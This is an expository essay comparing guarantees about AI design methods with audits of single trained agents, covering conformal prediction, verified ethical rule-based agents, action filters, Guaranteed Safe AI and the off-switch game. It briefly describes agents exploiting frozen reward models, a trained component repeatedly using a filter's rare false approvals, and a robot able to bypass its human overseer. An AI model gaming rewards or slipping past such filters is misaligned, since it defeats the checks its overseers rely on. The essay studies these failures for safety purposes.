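# Guarantees about an AI design method and audits of a single trained agent

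## Claims about a design method and claims about one agent

Developers, regulators and users of AI systems often want assurance that a system will follow certain rules, for example that a hospital robot will never withhold pain relief a patient needs or that an assistant will not help with a crime. That assurance can come from how developers build systems of that kind, or from examining the one system in use. These two sources can lead to different conclusions more easily in AI than in most engineering, because developers now train most AI systems instead of writing their behaviour by hand. In training, a program adjusts a model's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data or earn approval. Chance affects the result, so running the same program twice may produce two different systems.

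Researchers have long treated guarantees about a design method and audits of a single agent as separate sources of trust. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, lists testing, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and formal verification as ways to gain trust in a trained model. It puts theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms under a separate heading and reports a "dire lack" of them for the deep-learning techniques then in common use.

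### Methods, agents and principles

An agent, here, is any system that chooses actions or outputs in response to situations. A design method is a function that returns an agent. Its inputs are the code with its settings, the data, any feedback from people or other models, and a seed, the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Statisticians use a simpler form of the same idea. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) defines a learning algorithm as a map from data sets to fitted prediction rules. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds another input, hardware noise, which prevents even two runs with the same data, settings and seeds from ending in exactly the same weights.

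A fully specified method therefore fixes the code, the settings and the kind of data and feedback, and states what it leaves to chance. It determines a range of possible agents, some more probable than others. The definition must also exclude programs that ignore their data and print out weights somebody prepared beforehand, since such a program is also a function that returns an agent. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a way to check a training run without trusting the trainer, excludes them by capping the description length of an honest training procedure (in practice, the length of its source code), so that what the model learns must come from the data.

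A principle is a condition that an agent's behaviour must meet across a stated range of situations. The range is part of the principle, so "never exceeds the prescribed dose" is a different principle for a robot that works on one ward than for one that could work anywhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "contract" for something similar, an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a well-chosen test can disprove.

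Let M be a method, *a* an agent and S the range of situations. Let v(*a*, x) be 1 if agent *a* breaks the principle in situation x, and 0 otherwise. Let r(*a*) be the agent's violation rate, the share of situations in S in which it breaks the principle, weighted by how often each situation arises. An agent complies if v(*a*, x) = 0 for every x in S.

### Four claims

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
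|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every agent the method can produce complies | v(*a*, x) = 0 for every *a* that M can produce and every x in S |
| Share | At least a share 1 − δ of the method's agents comply | P(*a* complies) ≥ 1 − δ, with *a* drawn from M |
| Average | Compliance, averaged over the method's agents, is high | E[r(*a*)] ≤ α, with *a* drawn from M |
| Single agent | This agent complies | v(*a*\*, x) = 0 for every x in S, where *a*\* is the agent in question |

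Universal claims about trained systems exist, though for narrow properties. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves one for a type of neural-network layer. If the layer's components meet two mathematical conditions at every setting of the weights, the layer is monotone at every setting, meaning that raising an input never pushes the output the wrong way. Training only changes the weights, so the layer stays monotone at each step for any data set and any training objective. The paper contrasts this with checks after training, which certify one setting of the weights at a time.

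The share claim differs from the average claim because two methods can have the same average compliance but very different shares of agents that always comply. Suppose two methods each produce 100 agents that should never break a certain rule. Under method A, every agent breaks the rule in 1% of situations. Under method B, 99 agents never break it and one always does. Average compliance is 99% under both methods, but none of method A's agents always follows the rule, while 99 of method B's do.

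Which method is preferable depends on the use. If a company deploys one agent to all its customers, an agent from A will produce violations at a low, steady rate, while an agent from B has a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once. Faults are also easier to detect in B. Its bad agent fails the first test anyone gives it, whereas an agent from A has about a 5% chance of passing 299 randomly drawn tests in a row. A small change in the principle reverses the ranking: if violations are allowed in up to 1% of situations, all 100 agents from A comply, and B still has its one failure.

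Both patterns occur in practice. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposes separate measures for variation between training runs and for variation in one trained agent's performance from one attempt to the next. B varies only between runs, and A only within each agent. D'Amour and colleagues make a related distinction between two causes of failure. Sometimes the training data mislead every model in the same way, as when a classifier of skin lesions came to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. In other cases several solutions fit the data, and something as arbitrary as the seed determines which one a run finds. A method resembles A when its faults come from misleading data, and is more like B when they come from arbitrary choices among solutions.

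Statisticians have proved that a respectable method can behave like Method B, even though Method B may look contrived. Conformal prediction puts a range around a model's prediction and guarantees that the range will contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over both training sets and new cases. As Liang and Barber point out, this guarantee is consistent with a method that, with probability about α, returns a predictor whose ranges almost always miss, and otherwise returns one whose ranges almost never miss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs such a case for the version known as full conformal prediction. It assigns each of the n training examples a whole number from 0 to n − 1, then takes the remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by n. If the remainder is below a threshold near αn, which happens with probability close to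 α, the ranges will very probably miss every time; otherwise, they never miss. The guarantee still holds because it averages over training sets.

The textbook describes this construction as highly degenerate. However, Liang and Barber cite simulations in which full conformal prediction loses the stronger guarantee with plain linear regression, when the number of examples is close to the number of variables. They prove that stability restores the guarantee. If replacing some training examples barely changes the predictions, most training sets yield a reliable predictor. But stability is hard to establish for complex modern algorithms, and they cite a proof that no assumption-free test can certify it with much more power than guessing.

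A different version, split conformal prediction, directly supports a share claim if the data are independent draws from one source. It sets aside n₁ examples to calibrate the ranges, and with probability at least 1 − δ the finished predictor misses at a rate no higher than α + √(log(1/δ)/(2n₁)). With α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 examples set aside, at least 95% of training draws give a predictor that misses no more than about 13.9% of the time. Under a guarantee of this form, method B's bad agent would be counted as an exception rather than averaged in with the others.

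Guarantees for agents are often guarantees about an average. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far a newly optimised agent may depart from an older, safe one, and prove a bound on its expected rate of violations. They state that the bound holds on average over situations and draws of the calibration data.

### What follows from what

A universal claim implies a share claim for every δ and an average violation rate of zero. A share claim implies an average claim with α = δ, because an agent that fails to comply can at worst break the principle in every situation. An average claim implies much less about shares. If the average violation rate is at most α, then by Markov's inequality at most a share α/t of the agents can have a violation rate of t or more. An average of 1% allows at most 2% of agents to break the principle in at least half of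 all situations, and at most 10% to break it in at least a tenth of them. It does not imply that even one agent always complies, as method A shows.

Applying a claim about a design method to a particular agent also requires provenance, which is evidence that the stated method produced this agent and that nobody has changed it since. A claim about every agent the method produces, together with provenance, logically implies the claim about this agent. Without provenance, the theorem may be true but irrelevant to the system in use, which is why Choi and colleagues and *Training Witnesses* study how to verify a training record.

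A share claim, combined with knowing that an agent came from the method, gives only the odds that the agent complies. If 99% of a method's agents comply, a randomly drawn one complies with probability 99%. But developers rarely draw at random. They train several agents and keep the one that scores best, and if breaking the rule raises the score, the best scorer among method B's hundred agents is the one that breaks it. The share claim is still true, but it is no guide to the agent the developer deployed. Prinster and colleagues face a version of this problem in their own procedure, because choosing the most ambitious candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk has been underestimated by chance. Evidence about the agent itself, such as somebody having seen it break the rule, also overrides the odds.

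A single violation by one agent refutes the universal claim, provided that the situation is within the stated range and the agent was produced by the stated method. It does not refute a claim about the share of agents that comply. If 99 in 100 agents comply, occasional failures are expected, so testing that figure takes many training runs.

One complying agent is weak evidence that its method is reliable. It shows that the method can produce a complying agent, but even a method that fails half the time has an even chance of doing so on the first try. Suppose an observer starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the share of a method's agents that comply. After seeing one complying agent, the observer should put the chance that the next one complies at two in three.

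That pessimistic calculation can apply even to runs that differ only in their seed, because near-identical procedures often produce noticeably different agents. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) under two reward objectives, with three seeds for each. It measured a "dependence gap", used to judge whether a model's reasoning actually affects what it does. Under the objective that rewarded accuracy, the gap ranged from −0.070 to +0.110 across seeds, a spread larger than the difference between the two objectives. Three seeds are few, but they show that a single run could have supported opposite conclusions depending on its seed. D'Amour and colleagues found similar sensitivity in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, where models that scored equally well on ordinary held-out data diverged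 on tests designed to probe particular behaviours.

How much one agent reveals about the others depends on how similar the agents from different training runs are, and developers can influence that. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a training technique that cut the divergence between independently trained agents by up to two orders of magnitude. This consistency makes a single agent a better sample of its method, but consistent agents can still all fail to comply, as method A's perfectly consistent agents do.

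A claim about one agent also doesn't require a claim about its method. A complete check of one of method B's 99 good agents would show that the agent is good, regardless of how the method's other agents behave. The result would not apply to a replacement the developer trains later.

### Three families of design

Which of these claims anyone can hope to establish depends a good deal on how the agent works.

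Logic-based agents choose actions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements about the world. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a common pattern, in which the agent holds beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, drops the desires that its beliefs show to be unachievable, and adopts the rest as intentions, which it pursues by executing plans. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, wanted robots that perform an action only if they can prove it permissible in a formal logic of obligation and permission that humans have selected. A hospital robot of this design would combine three sets of formulas: the ethical code, general truths about time and action, and local facts such as the floor plan. Its designers could then claim that no robot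 running the code takes a forbidden action. They preferred proof to trial runs because a system can pass every test so far and fail the next. Two copies of such an agent with the same rules, facts and inputs normally reach the same decision, so a claim about the method differs little from a claim about one agent. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check an agent's choices against every combination of inputs it could receive, and stress that the result covers the agent's decisions and not their effects in the world. They can show that the agent never chooses something it believes to be unsafe, but not that its beliefs are correct.

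An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets it up as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot has to infer this from what the human does. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. In one of the paper's examples, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of θ and expects the human to act this way concludes that θ is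 probably around 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, and both players had understood this as a sign of near-indifference, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The best play therefore includes teaching as well as learning. An assistance game describes a problem but is not yet a design method, because different algorithms for playing it produce different agents. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains one such agent to help a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without prior knowledge of what the person wants to build, and sketches how the approach might one day train language models.

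Preference training adjusts a model using judgements about which outputs are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In some variants, an AI system supplies the judgements. Leike and colleagues based their case for reward modelling on the assumptions that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. Unlike a logic-based agent, a model trained this way contains no list of rules from which anyone could derive its decisions.

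### How much the description of a method must fix

Companies and researchers often say that a model was "trained with RLHF", a phrase that covers a large family of methods. It doesn't specify who gives the judgements and on what instructions, which model the training starts from, how far the training may move it, when the training stops, or whether the reward model stays fixed. Leike and colleagues cite early experiments in which agents learned to exploit frozen reward models, a fault that continued feedback can correct. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes newer workflows that retrain the reward model repeatedly, and others that select which comparisons people should judge next.

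A claim such as "models trained with RLHF do not deceive their users" therefore covers a set of models that nobody has defined. If a critic produces a deceptive model, a defender can reply that its makers did RLHF badly, and no fact settles the dispute. Specifying the preference data would not be enough either. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on data similar to their training data. They disagreed on other data, and disagreed more when their base models had been pretrained with different seeds. The language models trained with these reward models also differed, because each became closely fitted to the quirks of its own reward model.

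A description only has to specify what the truth of the claim depends on. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* leaves the data, the training objective and the optimiser entirely open, and this makes its claim stronger, because the proof never uses them. Claims about the behaviour of RLHF models plausibly depend on most of the choices just listed, in which case the description has to specify those choices.

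At the other extreme, a developer could fix everything down to the seed and, if it were possible, the hardware noise. The method could then produce only one agent, and a claim about the method would be a claim about that agent. A developer who fixes anything less has to decide what may vary. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that variation between runs can reflect the seed, the starting state of the training environment, implementation details or the settings, depending on which of these the experimenter lets change. A claim about the share of agents that comply depends on the same choice. If 99% comply when only the seed varies, the figure may be quite different when a new group of people supplies the feedback.

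## Proofs that cover every agent built from explicit rules

If a logic-based agent acts only on conclusions it has derived by stated rules, a proof about those rules covers every agent that uses them. But the proof takes as given the facts the agent starts from, the options it chooses between, and the rules. Most objections to the approach concern one of these assumptions.

### Acting only with a proof of permission

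Bringsjord and colleagues set two conditions for an ethically correct robot. It must take only permissible actions, and it must take every relevant action it is obligated to perform, except where obligations tie or conflict. To meet the first condition, the robot must prove "*a* is permissible" from Γ, the set of all formulas it reasons from, before it performs any meaningful action *a*.

Sound rules of inference never lead from true statements to a false one, so if everything in Γ is true, any action proved permissible is permissible. This holds for every robot built to the design, whichever hospital it works in and whatever led it to consider *a*, provided that Γ is true, the proof-checking program works, and the robot cannot act without passing the check. A search that runs out of time doesn't violate the first condition, because a robot without a proof doesn't act.

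It may well harm the second. When the logic doesn't settle a question, Bringsjord and colleagues would suspend the robot while human overseers settle it with the help of reasoning software. Withholding pain medication is their example of a forbidden act, yet a patient who is due pain relief has to wait in the meantime, so a check that only blocks actions can't guarantee that a robot does its duty.

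Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay a patient's expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. Of the four candidate codes they wrote down, only the one that forbids both acts implies the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the painkiller. The derivation also assumes that the robots carry out their most stringent obligations. Overseers can therefore use the result to choose a code, but they need the check on each action to keep the robots to it.

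An inconsistent Γ would be worse than an incomplete one. Bringsjord and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. These statements could easily all be true, but in standard deontic logic (the basic logic of obligation) they imply that Jones both ought to tell the patient and ought not to, which the logic counts as a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned this way about a colleague's lapse could prove any action permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that this is a problem because robots will work alongside people who fail in their duties, and they were trying to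 adapt logics that avoid it.

They also expected proof search to be slow in expressive logics, but thought the software of 2006 could handle the roughly four million formulas a robot might need. They conceded that the method is useless where humans can't state an ethical code in plain language, and recommended against deploying robots in such situations when lives are at stake.

### Choosing the least bad plan

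Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, and a robot that acts only when the rules permit it would be stuck. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues addressed this case in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They used ETHAN, a programming language for agents, to write controllers for an uncrewed aircraft. In normal flight the agent follows plans that its programmers supplied and checked against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people".

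Each concern has a rank, and higher ranks are worse to violate. The agent first compares two plans by their worst violations. If these have the same rank, it compares how many violations each plan has at that rank, then moves down rank by rank until it finds a difference. In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land. Landing in a field with people in it would violate a concern of rank 5. Landing on an empty road or in a field with power lines would put critical infrastructure at risk, which has rank 4. Near the power lines the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, which has rank 3, so the agent chooses the road.

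Dennis and colleagues then used program model checking, in which software works through every possible execution of a program, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. In the scenario they checked, another aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or vanish at any point, and each of three evasive plans may succeed or fail. The search covered 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property. Whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some concern, every plan it had not yet tried violated a concern at least as serious. They describe the alternatives as "even less ethical", which is slightly stronger than what they checked, because the properties allow ties.

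That result covers one program with three fixed plans. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a set of lecture slides, describes two further checks on the aircraft agent. One kept the plans fixed, varied which were available, and confirmed that the aircraft lands on a road only if it has no field to land in. The other used anonymous plans and tried every combination of concerns that they might violate. This covers any labels a planner could attach to the plans, but only for as many plans and concerns as the search includes. Covering every program written in the scheme requires a proof about the ordering itself.

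### Three plans on a runway

In another ETHAN scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Damage to the aircraft has rank 1, a collision with airport hardware rank 2, a collision with people rank 3, and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4. The planner offers three plans, and the table gives the number of violations on each label.

| Plan | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
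|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, through the runway lights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn right, towards a member of staff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue, towards a manned aircraft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent compares two plans by reading their rows from the left and prefers the plan with the smaller number in the first column where they differ, so it turns left.

Now let the labels be anything. The claim is that if the chosen plan violates a concern of rank k, every alternative violates a concern of rank k or higher. Suppose some alternative does not. Its row then has zeros in column k and every column to the left of it. The chosen plan has at least a 1 in column k, so it has the larger number in the first column where the two rows differ. The agent would then have preferred the alternative, which contradicts its choice. The proof does not depend on the content of the labels or the number of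 plans, so it covers every agent that chooses by this ordering. It does assume that the agent's program implements the ordering correctly, and model checking can provide evidence for that.

Suppose the planner overlooks the member of staff. It labels the right turn only with damage to the aircraft, so its row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, the best of the three. The agent turns right, towards the person. The theorem still holds, because the chosen plan as labelled violates only a concern of rank 1, and both alternatives violate concerns of rank 1 or higher. A more thorough model check would not have helped, because the agent handled the labels correctly.

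In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and colleagues accept the same limit in their work on verifying agents' decisions, where they replace □¬bad (nothing bad ever happens) with □B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad happens). They defend the weaker property by arguing that a guarantee about the outside world would need a model of that world, and that users, and even the modellers, might not notice the assumptions buried in it. They also argue that the agent often replaces a human operator, so it should be judged on whether it decides as the operator would, given the same information from its sensors. That seems a fair standard for the decision-making, though a good pilot may also distrust an instrument that a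 program accepts without question.

The guarantee also covers only the available plans. If the planner misses a safe landing site, the theorem still holds, but the agent loses its best option. Ruling out such omissions is computationally hard. In the setting of *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), a computer can efficiently compare two given plans, but deciding whether a better plan than a given one exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

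### Whether the rules are the right ones

An agent can also apply the wrong rules faithfully. For example, in the ETHAN program listing for the brake failure, Dennis and colleagues list the four ranks in the opposite order from their text, apparently by mistake. An agent that followed the listing literally would treat damage to itself as the worst violation and continue towards the manned aircraft, and the proof above would still cover it.

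Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a subtler error from their own work. They programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that allows some actions with bad side effects but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. If a fire broke out in the dark, the house was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate the residents. The programmers gave "lights on" a value of −1, because lighting consumes resources, and gave people's safety a value of 10. But the residents needed the lights to find their way out, so the program treated the lighting as a bad effect used to achieve a good one and classified the evacuation as impermissible.

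The program had applied the doctrine correctly. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against the common proposal that a system is correct by construction once its stakeholders have approved an explicit list of its values. The list looked straightforward, but they think many people would have missed the problem, particularly without training in how such systems reason. Even the developers could not agree on a fix at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource consumption as a further effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the evacuation.

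Their general remedy is to check that a system implements its ethical theory correctly, and separately that it does what people expect in chosen scenarios, such as the house always evacuating in a fire, by day or night. A proof of correct implementation can cover every agent that shares the reasoning code. Scenario checks test the particular rules somebody has written, and they catch only the errors somebody thought to look for.

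They also need an agreed answer, and many ethical dilemmas don't have one. Bringsjord and colleagues reply that they express no preference among ethical theories. Overseers may choose a code and even mix theories, for example by using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. This reply adequately defends the proof, since a proof that robots follow a code doesn't require the code to be right. But the proof guarantees only that the robots follow the chosen code, not that they act ethically. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey of working systems, concede that without an agreed moral framework, systems that weigh up ethical features will probably, at best, choose the right outcome most of the time.

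Explicit rules can also leave a choice undecided. The ETHAN aircraft has a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight, and its designers assumed that they knew every context it could enter and that it would be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, one might rank damage to property below harm to animals, and the other might rank it below harm to the aircraft. The rules would then not determine whether harm to animals or harm to the aircraft was worse. For unknown contexts, the designers suggest that the agent could query another program, which represents the new context, about which concrete outcomes count as breaches there. That would work only if both programs used terms such as "harm" with the same meaning.

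### Filters over unverified components

ETHAN's guarantee about how it chooses among plans holds even though the planner that supplies them is unverified. A separate filtering layer applies the same idea to any component that proposes actions. The survey by Dennis and Fisher traces this approach to an "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. The governor intercepts any proposed use of lethal force, collects evidence about the situation in logical form, and vetoes the action if it would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled.

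Let u be the component underneath, which might be a neural network, and let C be the filter's check on an action, based on the filter's estimate of the situation. If the action that u proposes passes C, the system performs it. Otherwise the system performs a fallback action that is known to pass, such as stopping. Every action the system performs then passes C, whatever u is, so developers can retrain the network with a new seed or replace it without a new proof. This is a universal claim about the method "train the component in any way, then put it behind this filter". It holds if no action can bypass the filter, a fallback that passes is always available, and the check finishes in time.

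However, the claim covers only what C checks. A series of actions can do harm even if each one passes, and Dennis's 2023 slides list reasoning over sequences of actions among the open questions. The component that proposes actions also affects how often the filter's mistakes matter. If C wrongly approves one action in a million, a component that chooses its proposals for unrelated reasons will rarely propose that action, but one trained to score highly despite the filter may find it and use it repeatedly.

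Vetoes also cannot prevent harm through inaction. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, therefore built a layer that can propose plans. It sits above an ordinary robot controller, simulates the outcome of each option, and ranks the outcomes by a version of Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety. They chose these laws as a familiar illustration, not as a workable code. In one experiment, a second robot, standing in for a person, walked towards a dangerous object. The first robot had orders to go to the same object, but it intercepted the second robot before carrying them out.

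Bremner and colleagues also verified the part of the layer that makes the choice. With two options, the model had 1,192 states, and each law took less than a minute to check. With three options, they gave up after a week. They had allowed every combination of comparisons between options, including circular ones in which option 1 is safer than 2, 2 is safer than 3, and 3 is safer than 1. After they ruled out circular combinations by assumption, each law took between 64 and 76 hours to check, and the model had about 1.7 million states, more than 1,400 times as many as with two options. By contrast, the short proof about ETHAN's ordering works for any number of plans.

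An assumption added to make a check feasible may be false. Bremner and colleagues offer informal proofs for theirs, and point to a technique in which a monitor runs alongside the deployed robot and reacts if the verification's assumptions fail. Much like the ETHAN researchers, they say that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they can show that it acts for the right reasons. Their experiments illustrate the difference. The simulator misjudged how long movements would take, so the robot approached its companion from the side instead of head-on, and the interception succeeded because the robot kept replanning.

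The gap between model and world was wider in an earlier project. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, set out to verify a governor that simulates the consequences of a robot's options and then rules some of them out. The verification placed the robot on a five-by-five grid, and Bremner and colleagues report that the probabilities it produced were very different from those measured in experiments with real robots.

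Perception is the hardest part to bring under the guarantee, because a filter depends on information about the world. Arkin's team called it a major assumption that a weapon could tell targets apart accurately "despite the fog of war", and their case studies supplied the relevant facts in advance. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) uses logic to derive a test statement from ethical principles for each planned action. The action is ethical only if that statement is true, and machine learning may help to judge whether it is. This keeps learned systems from supplying the ethics, but a wrong factual judgement can still let a wrong action through.

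Designers now mostly try to keep the learned parts small. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose robots for places such as nuclear waste stores. A rule-based agent makes every executive decision, and machine learning is limited to narrow jobs such as classifying images. All information passes through the agent, so an inspector could ask why the robot can't go to a certain point and receive the rule that forbids it. They had not yet built the system. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give a general definition of systems that optimise a task while following an ethical framework. Dennis and Fisher, in their 2024 paper, consider systems that learn their users' values, store them as explicit rules, and recheck themselves against standard scenarios as the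 rules change. A recheck would be needed after each change because a proof about the reasoning code would not show whether the newly learned rules were acceptable.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious proposal in this tradition would extend proofs to an AI system's effects on the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, calls for three components to accompany an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

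The proposal applies however the AI system was produced, even if no one can interpret it. A certificate is therefore a claim about one agent, or even one output. It becomes a claim about a method when developers adopt a procedure of releasing only what the verifier has certified. This procedure works like the filter above, but it checks predicted consequences in the world rather than only the proposed action and the filter's current beliefs.

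Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from an opaque learned simulator, through models fully audited by human experts, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. They consider standardised tests and automated attacks too weak for the verifier, and ask for at least a known limit on how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked.

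To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, they answer that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, that is 99% if the error rate is one in a million per step, but about 37% if it is one in 10,000. The formula lets a guarantee account for doubt about the model, but somebody still has to justify the value of ε, and in new situations that may be as hard as building the model.

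They also argue that if AI systems can become dangerous by reliably carrying out complicated plans, accurate enough world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works and may find it with a model that nobody else can read. A verifier has to rule out every harmful course of events, using a model that people have reason to trust. Their remaining reply, which is stronger, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

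People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest listing a set of things each person might do and proving safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict what anyone will do, but the larger the set, the fewer of the AI's actions anyone can prove safe. A robot that must allow for a person running in any direction at any moment may have to keep well away from people.

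The specification raises the smart-home problem on a larger scale. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts, and "harm" has disputed borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises against that measure. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this difficulty isn't special to their approach, because most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal. They also say that AI systems could help by proposing and criticising specifications, and that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise one.

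Writing the proofs was also very laborious in 2024, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the work. A checking program of a few hundred lines could confirm each proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Easier proofs would not fix a wrong world model or a poor specification, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues mostly suggest near-term uses where both can be simple, such as a computer that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For self-driving cars, where the model will sometimes be wrong, they propose monitors that detect when the model's assumptions fail and hand control to a backup system with a narrower specification and weaker assumptions about the road.

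## Theorems about ideal players in assistance games

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind Guaranteed Safe AI, described the kind of theorem he hopes someone will eventually prove about machines that learn. Its premises would specify the machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the environment, and the internal rewards that its learning algorithms optimise. Its conclusion would be that, with very high probability, the machine behaves almost as well for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could, however intelligent its components become.

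Such a theorem would be a claim about a design method, and the words "with very high probability" make it a share claim. It would compare the machine's behaviour with the best achievable behaviour, whereas the proofs about logic-based agents name a rule that the machine always follows. Russell thinks nobody is close to proving such a theorem for really intelligent machines, and he warns that a theorem with false axioms is only about "an imaginary world". Engineers have the same problem when they treat a steel beam as perfectly rigid, so they check that the real beam would bend very little. They also test what they build, but Russell notes that a successful test doesn't prove that other instances of the same system will behave the same way.

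The existing theorems are much narrower, and most concern assistance games. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, claims only that in simple cases there is a template for designing provably beneficial agents, under assumptions he calls reasonable "if not strictly true".

### The game

An assistance game has a set of possible states of the world, a set of actions for the human, another for the machine, and a set Θ of possible goals. A starting state and a goal θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. In the original definition by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, both players know the probabilities behind this draw, which are called the prior. At each step t both players act, both receive the same reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state. The human's policy πᴴ chooses actions using the current state and θ. The machine's policy πᴿ can use only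 the history of states and actions. The value of the two policies together is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A solution is a pair of policies that makes J as large as possible. If the designer takes the human's policy as given, the machine's best response is the policy that maximises J alongside it.

### Why an ideal machine waits

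The best-known theorem about these games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which considers a robot that could take an action worth U to the human. The robot doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

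A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. Its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. In every case max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

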